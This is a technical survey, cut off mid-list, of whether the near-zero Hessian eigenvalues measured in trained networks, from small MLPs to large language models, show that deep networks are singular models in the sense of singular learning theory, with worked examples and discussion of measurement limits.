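# Hessian degeneracy in trained neural networks as evidence that deep networks are singular

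## What a degenerate Hessian and a singular model are

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss (the quantity that training makes small) with respect to its parameters. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how sharply the loss curves upward or downward around a given setting of the parameters. Since 2016, researchers have computed these eigenvalues for trained networks and found nearly all of them close to zero. Many conclude from this that deep networks are singular statistical models, which roughly means that one can change their parameters without changing their predictions.

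Much of classical statistics assumes that models are not singular. Some textbook formulas for comparing models divide by the determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of its eigenvalues, so they fail if any eigenvalue is zero. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which supplies formulas that also hold for singular models. AI safety researchers have built on this theory in developmental interpretability, which uses a quantity from it to track how structure forms inside a network during training. Levine (2026) describes this approach in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

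### The loss and its curvatures

A network with d parameters, collected in a vector w, turns an input x into an output f(x, w). In statistical terms, this output defines a probability distribution p(y | x, w) over labels y. In classification the output gives a probability for each class, and in regression it gives the centre of a bell curve. The loss on one example is −log p(y | x, w), which amounts to cross-entropy in classification and squared error in regression.

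Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) distinguish two averages of this quantity in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The training loss is the average over the n training examples. The population loss, L(w), is the expected value over the whole distribution the examples come from. Nobody can compute the population loss of a real task exactly, but a held-out test set gives an estimate.

The Hessian ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a short step of length t along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λt². The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and the kernel is the space of directions with zero curvature. The rank and the dimension of the kernel add up to d, the number of weights. A Hessian is degenerate if at least one eigenvalue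 is exactly zero.

Zero curvature is a weaker condition than flatness. The one-parameter loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but it rises on both sides, so its minimum is isolated. A constant loss also has a second derivative of zero there, so the Hessian alone cannot distinguish the two.

### The two terms of the Hessian

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule splits the Hessian in two. Write z for the output vector f(x, w), J for the matrix of its first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and ℓ(z, y) for the loss on one example. Then

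∇²L = E[ Jᵀ (∂²ℓ/∂z²) J ] + E[ Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²fₖ ]

where E averages over the training examples (for the training loss) or over the whole distribution (for the population loss). The first part is the Gauss–Newton term and the other is the second-derivative term; Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, calls them G and H.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) explain what each term contributes in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. The Gauss–Newton term is the Hessian you get by replacing the network with its linear approximation in the parameters. For squared error and cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues. The second-derivative term contains all the information about how the network's function curves, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. Each of its summands has a factor ∂ℓ/∂zₖ, which in regression is the prediction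 error, so the term is zero wherever the model fits every example exactly. Many analyses therefore omit it, but Dauphin and colleagues argue that it matters during training, when the errors are not yet zero.

### Regular, singular and minimally singular models

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Its entries are

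I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[ (∂ log p/∂wᵢ) (∂ log p/∂wⱼ) ]

with inputs from the data distribution and labels from the model's own p(y | x, w). For a unit direction v, the number vᵀI(w)v is the mean squared rate at which the log-probability of a label changes as the parameters move along v. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue means that some small move leaves every prediction unchanged to first order.

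Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, follow Watanabe's conventions. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. Any other model is strictly singular. Wei and colleagues average over the true labels in the Fisher matrix, which makes no difference at a parameter where the model matches the truth. Watanabe's term "singular" covers both regular and strictly singular models, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) keeps that usage. Lau and colleagues use "singular" to mean "not regular", which is simpler and closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

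A network can fail the first condition merely because its hidden neurons can be reordered. Swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different parameter vector that computes the same function. These copies are generally separate from one another, and ordinary statistics may still work near each one. Failures of the Fisher matrix condition matter more. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) accordingly defines singularity by that condition alone, without reference to learning. A model is singular at w if the Fisher information matrix there is not positive definite, and singular as a whole if this happens at any w.

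The mildest kind of singularity depends on the true distribution of labels, q(y | x), as well as on the model. A parameter w is true if p(y | x, w) equals q(y | x), and the truth is realisable if at least one true parameter exists. In that case, the population loss at w minus its value at a true parameter is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the truth. Wei and colleagues call a pair of model and truth minimally singular if, around every true parameter, suitable local coordinates turn K into a sum of r squares, c₁u₁² + c₂u₂² + …, with positive coefficients and r smaller than d. The loss is then purely quadratic in r directions and exactly flat in the other d − r, and the true parameters form a smooth surface.

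Such a model poses little difficulty for classical statistics. Liam Carroll's introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* works through an example in which removing the free parameter leaves a regular model that computes the same functions. Wei and colleagues state that neural networks cannot in general be simplified this way.

### Where the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix

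*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) shows that, for squared error and cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton term equals the Fisher information matrix, provided both average over the same inputs. They are equal at every parameter, so the Hessian of the population loss is the Fisher information matrix plus the second-derivative term.

At a true parameter w₀ the second-derivative term disappears. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) work this out in the preprint of *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* for regression with unit noise, where K(w) is half the mean squared distance between f(x, w) and f(x, w₀). Differentiating K twice gives a term in which the second derivatives of f are multiplied by f(x, w) − f(x, w₀), and at w₀ that difference is zero for every input. Labels may still be noisy, so the error on a single example need not be zero, but the errors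 at each input average to zero.

The identity does not depend on regression. The second derivative of log p equals the second derivative of p divided by p, minus the product of two first derivatives of log p. Average this over labels drawn from p itself. The first piece becomes the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so it drops out. What remains, with the sign reversed because the loss is −log p, is

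∇²L(w₀) = I(w₀).

If the population Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at a true parameter, then so does the Fisher information matrix, and the model is singular by definition. In regression, as Carroll's post also states, this means that the derivatives of f with respect to the individual parameters are linearly dependent as functions of the input. The weights can then be moved in some direction without changing f, to first order, at any input.

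A degenerate Hessian does not necessarily mean that the model is singular if it occurs away from a true parameter. For inputs with mean square 1, the one-parameter model f(x) = eʷx is regular because different values of w give different functions and the Fisher information is positive everywhere. If the true function is x, the squared-error loss is (eʷ − 1)² plus a constant. Its second derivative, 2eʷ(2eʷ − 1), is zero at eʷ = ½, which is an inflection point on the slope down to the minimum.

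### A network with two parameters

The network f(x) = abx has one linear hidden neuron, with input weight a and output weight b. Let the inputs again have mean square 1 and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance ½, so the squared error equals −log p up to a constant. If the true function is x, then K = (ab − 1)². Its Hessian has rows (2b², 4ab − 2) and (4ab − 2, 2a²).

At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian are 2. The eigenvalues are 4, in the direction (1, 1), and 0, in the direction (1, −1). The minima form the hyperbola ab = 1, a smooth curve without crossings, because multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The kernel at (1, 1) is the tangent to that curve. A straight step along the tangent, to (1 + t, 1 − t), raises the loss to t⁴, while the loss stays exactly zero along the hyperbola. With u = ab − 1 as a coordinate,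 the loss is u², so it depends on the two parameters only through their product. This pair of model and truth is therefore minimally singular.

The size of the nonzero eigenvalue is a poor indicator of the function the network computes. The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (2, ½), but the eigenvalue is 4 at the first point and 8.5 at the second.

Now let the true function be zero. The loss becomes a²b², and the minima are the points where a = 0 or b = 0, two lines that cross at the origin. The Hessian has the rows (2b², 4ab) and (4ab, 2a²). At (1, 0) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as on the hyperbola, and the minima near this point form a straight line. At the origin both eigenvalues are 0, but the loss still grows as t⁴ along the diagonal (t, t). If the rank counted effective parameters, the network would have none at the origin, the kind of answer Carroll's post calls ridiculous.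 Levine uses the same loss to introduce the theory's alternative to counting parameters.

So a degenerate Hessian need not signal a crossing or a sharp point in the set of minima. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves a stronger result for networks whose outputs depend smoothly on their parameters. For fixed training inputs and almost every choice of target outputs, the set of parameters that fit all the targets exactly contains no singular points, meaning points where the matrix of first derivatives of all the training outputs loses full rank. If such targets can be fit exactly and the network has more parameters (d) than the training set has output numbers (m), the perfect fits form a smooth surface of dimension d − m. Under squared error, the Hessian's kernel has the same dimension, which can be very large. In the two-parameter network with the single training input x = 1, for example,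 every target gives a smooth hyperbola except 0, which gives the crossing.

The example also shows that the Hessian can be nondegenerate where the Fisher matrix is degenerate. The Fisher matrix of abx at (a, b) has rows (2b², 2ab) and (2ab, 2a²), whatever the true function is. Its determinant is zero everywhere, so the model is singular at every parameter. But when the true function is zero, the Hessian at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 6 and −2. The model does not fit the true function there, so the Hessian term containing the model's second derivatives is nonzero and removes the degeneracy.

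### The argument in four premises

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) concluded from histograms of eigenvalues that the Hessian in deep learning is degenerate. Murfet and colleagues cite this work next to their statement that layered networks are strictly singular, which they also prove without relying on any histogram. Inferring from the histograms alone that a model is singular requires four premises.

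1. **The measured eigenvalues of trained networks are mostly near zero.** This is an empirical claim about particular networks, datasets and methods of measurement.

2. **Near zero stands for exactly zero.** The definitions turn on exact zeros. Linear regression on two independent inputs, one with variance 1 and one with variance 10⁻⁶, is a perfectly regular model, and one of its curvatures is a million times smaller than the other.

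3. **What holds of the training loss where training stops also holds of the population loss at a minimum.** Sagun and colleagues themselves report that training ends with a small gradient that is not zero, and that small negative eigenvalues remain, which no minimum of a smooth loss can have. Exact zeros can mislead as well. Fit the same two-input regression to a single example, and the training loss is exactly flat in one direction merely because one example cannot determine two weights; the population loss has no flat direction. The identity with the Fisher matrix asks for still more, a minimum at which the model reproduces the truth, and Murfet and colleagues grant that real-world distributions are not realisable.

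4. **A degenerate population Hessian makes the model singular in a way that matters for learning.** At a true parameter the first half is a matter of definition. The second half is not, because a minimally singular model behaves like a regular model with fewer parameters. Singular learning theory is after the degree of degeneracy, which it expresses by the local learning coefficient, the exponent that governs how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. On the hyperbola and at the crossing of the two lines the Hessian is degenerate alike, and the loss around the two points has quite different shapes.

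## What measurements of the Hessian's eigenvalues found

Researchers have measured Hessian eigenvalues in networks with as few as 18 parameters and as many as 120 billion. The Hessian of a network with d parameters has d² entries, so they can compute every eigenvalue only when the network is small. For larger networks they estimate the eigenvalue distribution, and these estimates are least precise near zero, where nearly all the eigenvalues lie.

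### Exact spectra of small networks

In a 2016 paper first titled *Singularity of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessians of their networks exactly. They trained one set of networks to classify 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A network with ten hidden neurons had 7,960 parameters. After training, the Hessian's eigenvalues clustered around zero, and networks with more hidden neurons had more eigenvalues there.

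Sagun and colleagues also trained networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters on a simpler task, telling apart points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two eigenvalues lay outside the bulk, and enlarging the network only added eigenvalues at and around zero. The pattern was the same with squared error as with cross-entropy. When the researchers made the clusters wide enough to overlap, the two outliers grew by more than they had varied across 5,000 runs from different starting points. They concluded that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data.

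In the paper, Sagun and colleagues cite Watanabe's 2007 article *Almost All Learning Machines Are Singular* but do not use singular learning theory. Their immediate conclusion is that recent proofs about the convergence of gradient descent, which assumed a Hessian without zero eigenvalues, need modification before they apply to deep learning.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues tested these conclusions on somewhat larger networks in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017). They drew data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with one class per cluster. Each network had two hidden layers of 30 neurons and between 4,022 and 5,510 parameters. In the main experiment, the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap matched the number of classes.

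The match is less exact in the paper's appendix, which compares three ways of separating outliers from the bulk. One can cut at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, at the largest ratio between them, or at a threshold read off from the bend in a plot of the ranked eigenvalues. For ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on all examples at once, the counts are:

| Clusters | Parameters | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Bend in the plot |
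|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

With 20 clusters, the largest gap gave only 4 outliers. When the researchers instead used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, the gap and the ratio gave 2 and 3 respectively for the same 20 clusters, while the bend still gave 21. So the number of outliers is close to the number of classes with a sensible threshold, but the spectrum does not always make it obvious where that threshold should go.

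Sagun, Evci and colleagues continued training long after the loss had stopped improving noticeably, and some eigenvalues were still negative. These were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. In MNIST networks with 10 to 70 hidden neurons, the proportion of negative eigenvalues stayed roughly constant as network size increased.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues also asked whether flat directions connect different solutions. Earlier work had suggested that training with large batches ends in narrow basins, separate from the wide ones that small batches find. They trained a plain version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used batches of 1,000 images for 25,000 steps, then batches of 32 for another 25,000. Accuracy rose by about 1%, and they found no loss barrier along the straight line between the two endpoints. Because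 the small-batch run began where the large-batch run had ended, this experiment does not show whether independently trained networks are connected in the same way.

### Estimating the spectrum of a large network

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, studied networks with more than ten million parameters. Their method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, never writes down the Hessian. It needs only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen vector, which costs about as much as a few gradient computations. It works as follows:

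1. Draw a random vector v. On average, it contains equal amounts of every eigenvector.
2. Multiply repeatedly by H to get v, Hv, H²v and so on, and make each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is the Lanczos algorithm. Ghorbani and colleagues run it for 90 steps.
3. Restrict H to the space that these vectors span. The result is a 90 × 90 matrix, small enough to solve exactly. Each of its eigenvalues stands for a group of eigenvalues of H, and the squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector estimates what fraction of all eigenvalues belong to that group.
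4. Replace each of the 90 values by a Gaussian bell curve with variance 10⁻⁵, scale the curve by the estimated fraction, and add up the curves.
5. Repeat with other random vectors and average the results.

The 90 values and their weights give the correct average of any polynomial of degree up to 179 over the eigenvalues, with each eigenvalue weighted according to v. A polynomial of high degree can approximate the bell curve well, but narrower curves need higher degrees and therefore more steps. To check the method, Ghorbani and colleagues computed all the eigenvalues of an MNIST network with 15,910 parameters. The area between the estimated curve and the exact one was about 0.0012.

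However, the exact curve in this comparison was smoothed in the same way. The smoothing has a variance of 10⁻⁵, or a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 produces nearly the same curve as an eigenvalue of zero. The comparison shows that the method estimates the smoothed spectrum accurately, but small eigenvalues can't be distinguished from zero in that spectrum.

Ghorbani and colleagues used the method to follow image-recognition networks through training on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps. For the rest of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

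The outliers depended on the architecture as well as the data. They were far from the bulk in networks without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of the current batch. With batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalues were much closer to the rest.

A count of eigenvalues also doesn't show how much the small ones add up to. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this with the L1 energy, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small ball around zero contributed almost half of the L1 energy. Tiny eigenvalues can contribute this much if there are enough of them. For example, 460,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001 have the same sum as 46 eigenvalues of 1, even though 0.0001 is only about a thirtieth of the smoothing width.

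On ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 had an L1 energy of 0.434 at the end of training, against 0.449 for the positive ones. If Ghorbani and colleagues computed these energies from the smoothed curve, as their description suggests, the two are partly similar because smoothing spreads eigenvalues of exactly zero equally to both sides. But the sums of squares, which depend less on tiny eigenvalues, were also fairly close, at 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones. On CIFAR-10, these sums were 0.025 and 0.179. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that negative eigenvalues look negligible in small experiments because a network can fit a small dataset almost perfectly, while even much larger models fail to fit ImageNet that well.

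### What the outliers and the bulk consist of

Papyan estimated the spectrum of the Hessian of VGG11, an image-recognition network with 28 million parameters, and of the two terms that make up that Hessian. To save memory, Papyan's version of the Lanczos algorithm skips the step that keeps the vectors perpendicular, so some eigenvalues appear several times, as "ghosts". When more precision was needed, Papyan first computed the C largest eigenvalues separately, where C is the number of classes, and then estimated the rest.

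The Hessian's spectrum again had a bulk and about C outliers. The outliers appeared at nearly the same places in the spectrum of the Gauss–Newton term, and the second-derivative term had none. But most of the bulk's energy came from the second-derivative term, most clearly on the training set. On test data, the Gauss–Newton term had a bulk of comparable size and accounted for the larger eigenvalues in the bulk of the full Hessian.

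Papyan found that the second-derivative term was never negligible, which contradicts the 2017 paper by Sagun, Evci and colleagues, which argued that this term can be ignored late in training. The Gauss–Newton term grew during the early epochs and then shrank, in some runs until it was negligible compared with the second-derivative term. The Gauss–Newton term equals the Fisher information matrix on the same inputs, and the Fisher matrix is what defines a singular model. A histogram of the whole training Hessian's eigenvalues can therefore be a poor guide to those of the Fisher matrix.

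For a VGG11 trained on 1,351 MNIST images per class and measured on test images, Papyan also found that the density of the second-derivative term's eigenvalues fell away from zero as |λ|^−2.7, almost symmetrically on the positive and negative sides. A finer estimate, based on the logarithms of the eigenvalues, gave an exponent of −2.2. Both estimates describe a power law, which has the same shape at every scale, so there is no natural boundary between eigenvalues that are near zero and eigenvalues that are not.

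In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), Papyan explained why there are about C outliers. The Gauss–Newton term is an average of outer products of vectors with themselves, where each vector describes how the network's output for one class on one example responds to the parameters. These vectors are not centred by subtracting their mean, so a large mean adds a large eigenvalue. They form groups, one for each pair of true class and output class. Late in training, the groups that share a true class gather around a common centre, and the C centres lie far apart. Papyan approximately predicted the C outliers from these centres alone, for several architectures and datasets. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) shows ten outliers for VGG11 on ten-class datasets, with both training and test data.

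The gap between the outliers and the bulk can come from depth as well as from classes, at least in linear networks. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyses these networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If every layer has r nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) and they are nearly equal, the Gauss–Newton term has r² eigenvalues that are about L times as large as the next group, where L is the number of layers.

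### Transformers and language models

The networks discussed so far are small by current standards, and most classify images. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and their outputs range over thousands of possible tokens (words or pieces of words).

The same pattern appears in a transformer small enough for an exact calculation. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) uses a simplified GPT model that learns to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero, and the largest is about 217.

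Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Keeping the Lanczos vectors orthogonal would have taken too much memory, and without that step spurious copies of eigenvalues ("ghosts") soon appear. Granziol therefore stopped after ten steps, which summarises the 70 billion eigenvalues with ten values. On Wikipedia text, the value 0.0145 had nearly all the weight. The other nine values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000, and their combined weight corresponds to roughly 50 eigenvalues. On news text, the dominant value was about 0.000001. Granziol leaves open whether it represents exact zeros or very small curvatures.

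The large negative eigenvalues surprised Granziol, because they mean that the loss could still fall steeply in some directions. They may be related to the choice of text. For Pythia-12B, a language model with public training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of that data, but remained on other text. The model was not trained to minimise the loss on unfamiliar text, so there is little reason to expect its trained weights to be at a minimum of that loss.

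Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, then analyzed OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, again with ten steps, and again found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data OpenAI used for training. They also approximate the product Hv by comparing the gradients at two nearby points, and the measured spectrum depends on the distance between the points. In the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, clear outliers appeared when this distance was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

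These large-scale measurements show that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, but they give almost no information about the smaller ones. Other studies have examined how the eigenvalues decay. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a simple power law, and *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported the same for language models. Both papers present the power law as refining the older picture, in which a few eigenvalues are large and the others are nearly zero.

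The most detailed measurement of a language model's Hessian spectrum comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters, 150 million of them outside the token input and output layers, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They then ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and kept all the vectors orthogonal, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory. This let them resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest, with error bounds. They note that runs of 10 to 20 steps resolve the small eigenvalues poorly.

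The spectrum often splits into two parts. At small and medium batch sizes, it has about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the layer that turns the network's internal state into token scores. This resembles the one-outlier-per-class rule, with tokens as the classes. Below this group, the eigenvalues decline gradually, with the i-th largest proportional to i^−α, where α is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton term and 0.65 for the full Hessian. The full Hessian also has negative eigenvalues.

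Papyan's exponents describe the density of eigenvalues at each size, whereas α describes how size falls with rank. The density exponent is 1 + 1/α (with a minus sign), so an α of 0.65 corresponds to about 2.5, between Papyan's 2.2 and 2.7. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Papyan measured only the second-derivative term, in a very different network. An α of 0.65 would also fit Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that small eigenvalues carry much of the energy. If this decline continued through the whole tail, the smallest 90% of its eigenvalues would account for more than half of its sum.

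Meterez and colleagues computed these spectra on 10 million tokens. Using 100 million made no significant difference, even among the small eigenvalues, so the result is probably better evidence about the population loss than a Hessian computed on 1,000 images.

The premise that most eigenvalues are near zero therefore holds for transformers if "near zero" means small compared with the largest. But the small eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues could resolve are not zero. An α of 0.96 implies that the 10-millionth largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term is only about 80 times smaller than the 100,000th. More than 90% of the network's eigenvalues rank below the 10-millionth, and any exact zeros must be among them.

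## Whether eigenvalues near zero show exact degeneracy

A finite training set cannot determine every parameter of a very large model, so the training Hessian would have some zero eigenvalues even if neural networks were regular models.

### Zeros that come from too few examples

Sagun, Evci and colleagues partly explain the bulk by bounding the rank of the Gauss–Newton term. In a network with a single output, each training example adds a rank-1 matrix to this term, the product of a gradient vector with its own transpose. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so with N examples and d parameters, at least d − N eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton term are exactly zero.

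Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, give the version for a classifier with C classes. Example i contributes JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ, where Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the C outputs. The C × C matrix Aᵢ is diag(p) − ppᵀ, with p the vector of predicted probabilities. Its rank is only C − 1, because adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. Summing over the examples gives

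rank of the Gauss–Newton term ≤ N(C − 1).

The bound does not depend on the network's width or depth. The table applies it to some networks whose spectra researchers have measured. The values in the last two columns are calculated from the sizes of the networks and datasets and are not results from the papers.

| Network and data | Parameters | N(C − 1) | Eigenvalues that must be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
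| 10 hidden neurons, 1,000 MNIST images | 7,960 | 9,000 | none |
| 70 hidden neurons, 1,000 MNIST images | 55,660 | 9,000 | 84% |
| VGG11, 50,000 images in ten classes | 28 million | 450,000 | 98% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 460,000 | 450,000 | 2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 12 million | 1.3 billion | none |
| Transformer, 10 million tokens | 168 million | 82 billion | none |

Nearly the whole bulk of VGG11's Gauss–Newton term would appear in any model with that many parameters, so it is not evidence of singularity. Neither are the zeros that Sagun and colleagues gained by adding hidden neurons while keeping 1,000 images. But the bound explains very little of the ResNet-32 spectrum, in which more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were near zero, and nothing about the last two networks.

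The bound also leaves out the second-derivative term, where a single example can contribute a high-rank matrix. And it doesn't apply to the population loss, which averages over unlimited inputs. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* (Arjevani, 2026) makes this point. The bulk of eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber parameters, so a shortage of examples can't be the general cause.

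### Small curvatures and exact zeros

The eigenvalues in the bulk may be small but not exactly zero, and the smoothed spectra of large image classifiers cannot rule this out.

Regular models can easily have eigenvalues near zero. One example is a model that predicts y with a polynomial of degree nine in x, where x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance 1. This model is regular because different coefficients give different functions and the Fisher information matrix, with entries 1/(i + j + 1) for i and j from 0 to 9, is positive definite. But the matrix's eigenvalues range from 1.75 down to about 10⁻¹³, and seven of the ten are below 0.003, the approximate width of that smoothing.

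Physicists call a model "sloppy" when its eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, often at roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale, with no clear line between directions that matter and directions that don't. If neural networks are sloppy, the bulk of eigenvalues near zero is the lower part of a very wide spectrum. The gradual decline that Meterez and colleagues measured fits this alternative description well, as far down as they could resolve the eigenvalues. Both descriptions can be true if a network has some exact zeros and a sloppy spectrum in its other directions.

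Confident predictions also make curvatures small. With two classes, the matrix Aᵢ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided model but about 0.001 when the model gives one class a probability of 99.9%. This can happen even in a regular model, such as logistic regression with a single weight. If the two classes are perfectly separable, training increases the weight without limit and the curvature of the loss approaches zero. Growing confidence may partly explain why Papyan saw the Gauss–Newton term shrink late in training.

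Treating every eigenvalue below some threshold as zero gives a rank that depends on the units of the parameters. Sun and Nielsen define such a rank, the ε-rank, as the number of eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix that are at least ε. It can't exceed the true rank, which doesn't depend on the units. Expressing a weight in units a thousand times smaller divides its curvature by a million, but a curvature of zero stays zero.

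How much a small curvature matters depends on the amount of data. Sun and Nielsen approximate the Bayesian cost of a model, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, as the misfit at the best parameters ŵ plus a complexity term

−log E[ exp(−(n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)) ],

where n is the number of examples, H is the Hessian at ŵ and the average runs over the prior distribution of w. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, centred at ŵ. The average then splits into one factor per eigenvector. A direction with curvature c contributes the factor 1/√(1 + nc), so it adds ½ log(1 + nc) to the cost.

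With 50,000 examples, the penalty is 5.4 for a direction with curvature 1, about 2 for curvature 0.001, and about 0.02 for curvature 10⁻⁶, so the last direction is practically flat at this sample size. With 50 million examples, its penalty rises to about 2, and then grows by nearly ½ log 10 for every tenfold increase in data, as it would for any other parameter. A direction with exactly zero curvature adds no penalty in this approximation, however large n becomes.

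A direction stops being effectively flat and starts to count as a parameter when its curvature c is around 1/n. For 50,000 examples that is 0.00002, far below the smoothing width of 0.003, so a spike at zero in a smoothed spectrum can include many directions that the training data determine quite well. Directions with even smaller curvature can also matter in total, since 460,000 of them with curvature 10⁻⁶ would add about 11,000 to the complexity penalty, or 0.22 per training image.

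Another test is the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues. Exact zeros have no spacing between them, whereas the eigenvalues of a typical random matrix rarely lie very close together. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) examines these spacings for two logistic regressions, which have no hidden layer. The regression on raw MNIST pixels was much more degenerate than the other, which used features that a ResNet-34 had extracted from CIFAR-10 images. The spacings for the second regression matched those of a random matrix even with the smallest eigenvalues included.

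The depth of the fitted model can't explain this difference. A likely cause is that some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always black, so the weights attached to them have no effect. These weights produce exact zero eigenvalues, for the population loss too, but the zeros disappear if one deletes the weights. The test also seems rather insensitive, because the CIFAR-10 spacings looked random even though a ten-class logistic regression has at least one exact zero eigenvalue per input feature, about a tenth of the total.

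### Stopping short of a minimum

The Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix at a true parameter, but the remaining negative eigenvalues show that training doesn't even reach a minimum. Sagun, Evci and colleagues note that people usually stop training at an arbitrary point and that reaching a minimum might take exponentially long. They doubt that such fine detail matters much for test accuracy.

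For singularity it does matter, but not only as an objection. Suppose the loss is constant along some curve γ(s) through parameter space. Differentiating twice, as Arjevani does, gives

γ̇ᵀ ∇²L γ̇ = −∇L · γ̈,

where γ̇ is the curve's velocity and γ̈ its acceleration. At a minimum the gradient ∇L is zero, so the curvature along the curve is zero as well. Elsewhere, a bent curve has a tangent with a small positive or negative curvature, even though the loss along the curve itself does not change at all.

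The network f(x) = abx shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true function is again x and training stops at a = b, with ab slightly different from 1. The smaller eigenvalue of the Hessian is then 2 − 2ab, which is −0.02 if ab = 1.01 and +0.02 if ab = 0.99, although this network is singular at every parameter.

Small nonzero eigenvalues, even a spike of them near zero, are therefore only weak evidence for or against exact degeneracy. The Gauss–Newton term is more reliable because it contains no second derivatives of the network. Any direction in parameter space that leaves all outputs unchanged gives this term an eigenvalue of exactly zero, whether or not training has finished.

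### Exact zeros in the population loss

Arjevani avoids these measurement problems by calculating the population Hessian for networks small enough to analyse. One is the 18-parameter network from the 2016 experiments with two Gaussian clusters. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each and two outputs. The network can represent the best possible classifier exactly, so a true parameter exists and the Hessian there equals the Fisher information matrix.

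In Arjevani's experiments, the optimiser Adam consistently converged to one family of minima. There the kernel has dimension 12, and only 6 of the 18 eigenvalues are nonzero. The flat directions have several sources:

- **Rescaling (4 directions).** Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing. There is one such direction per hidden neuron.
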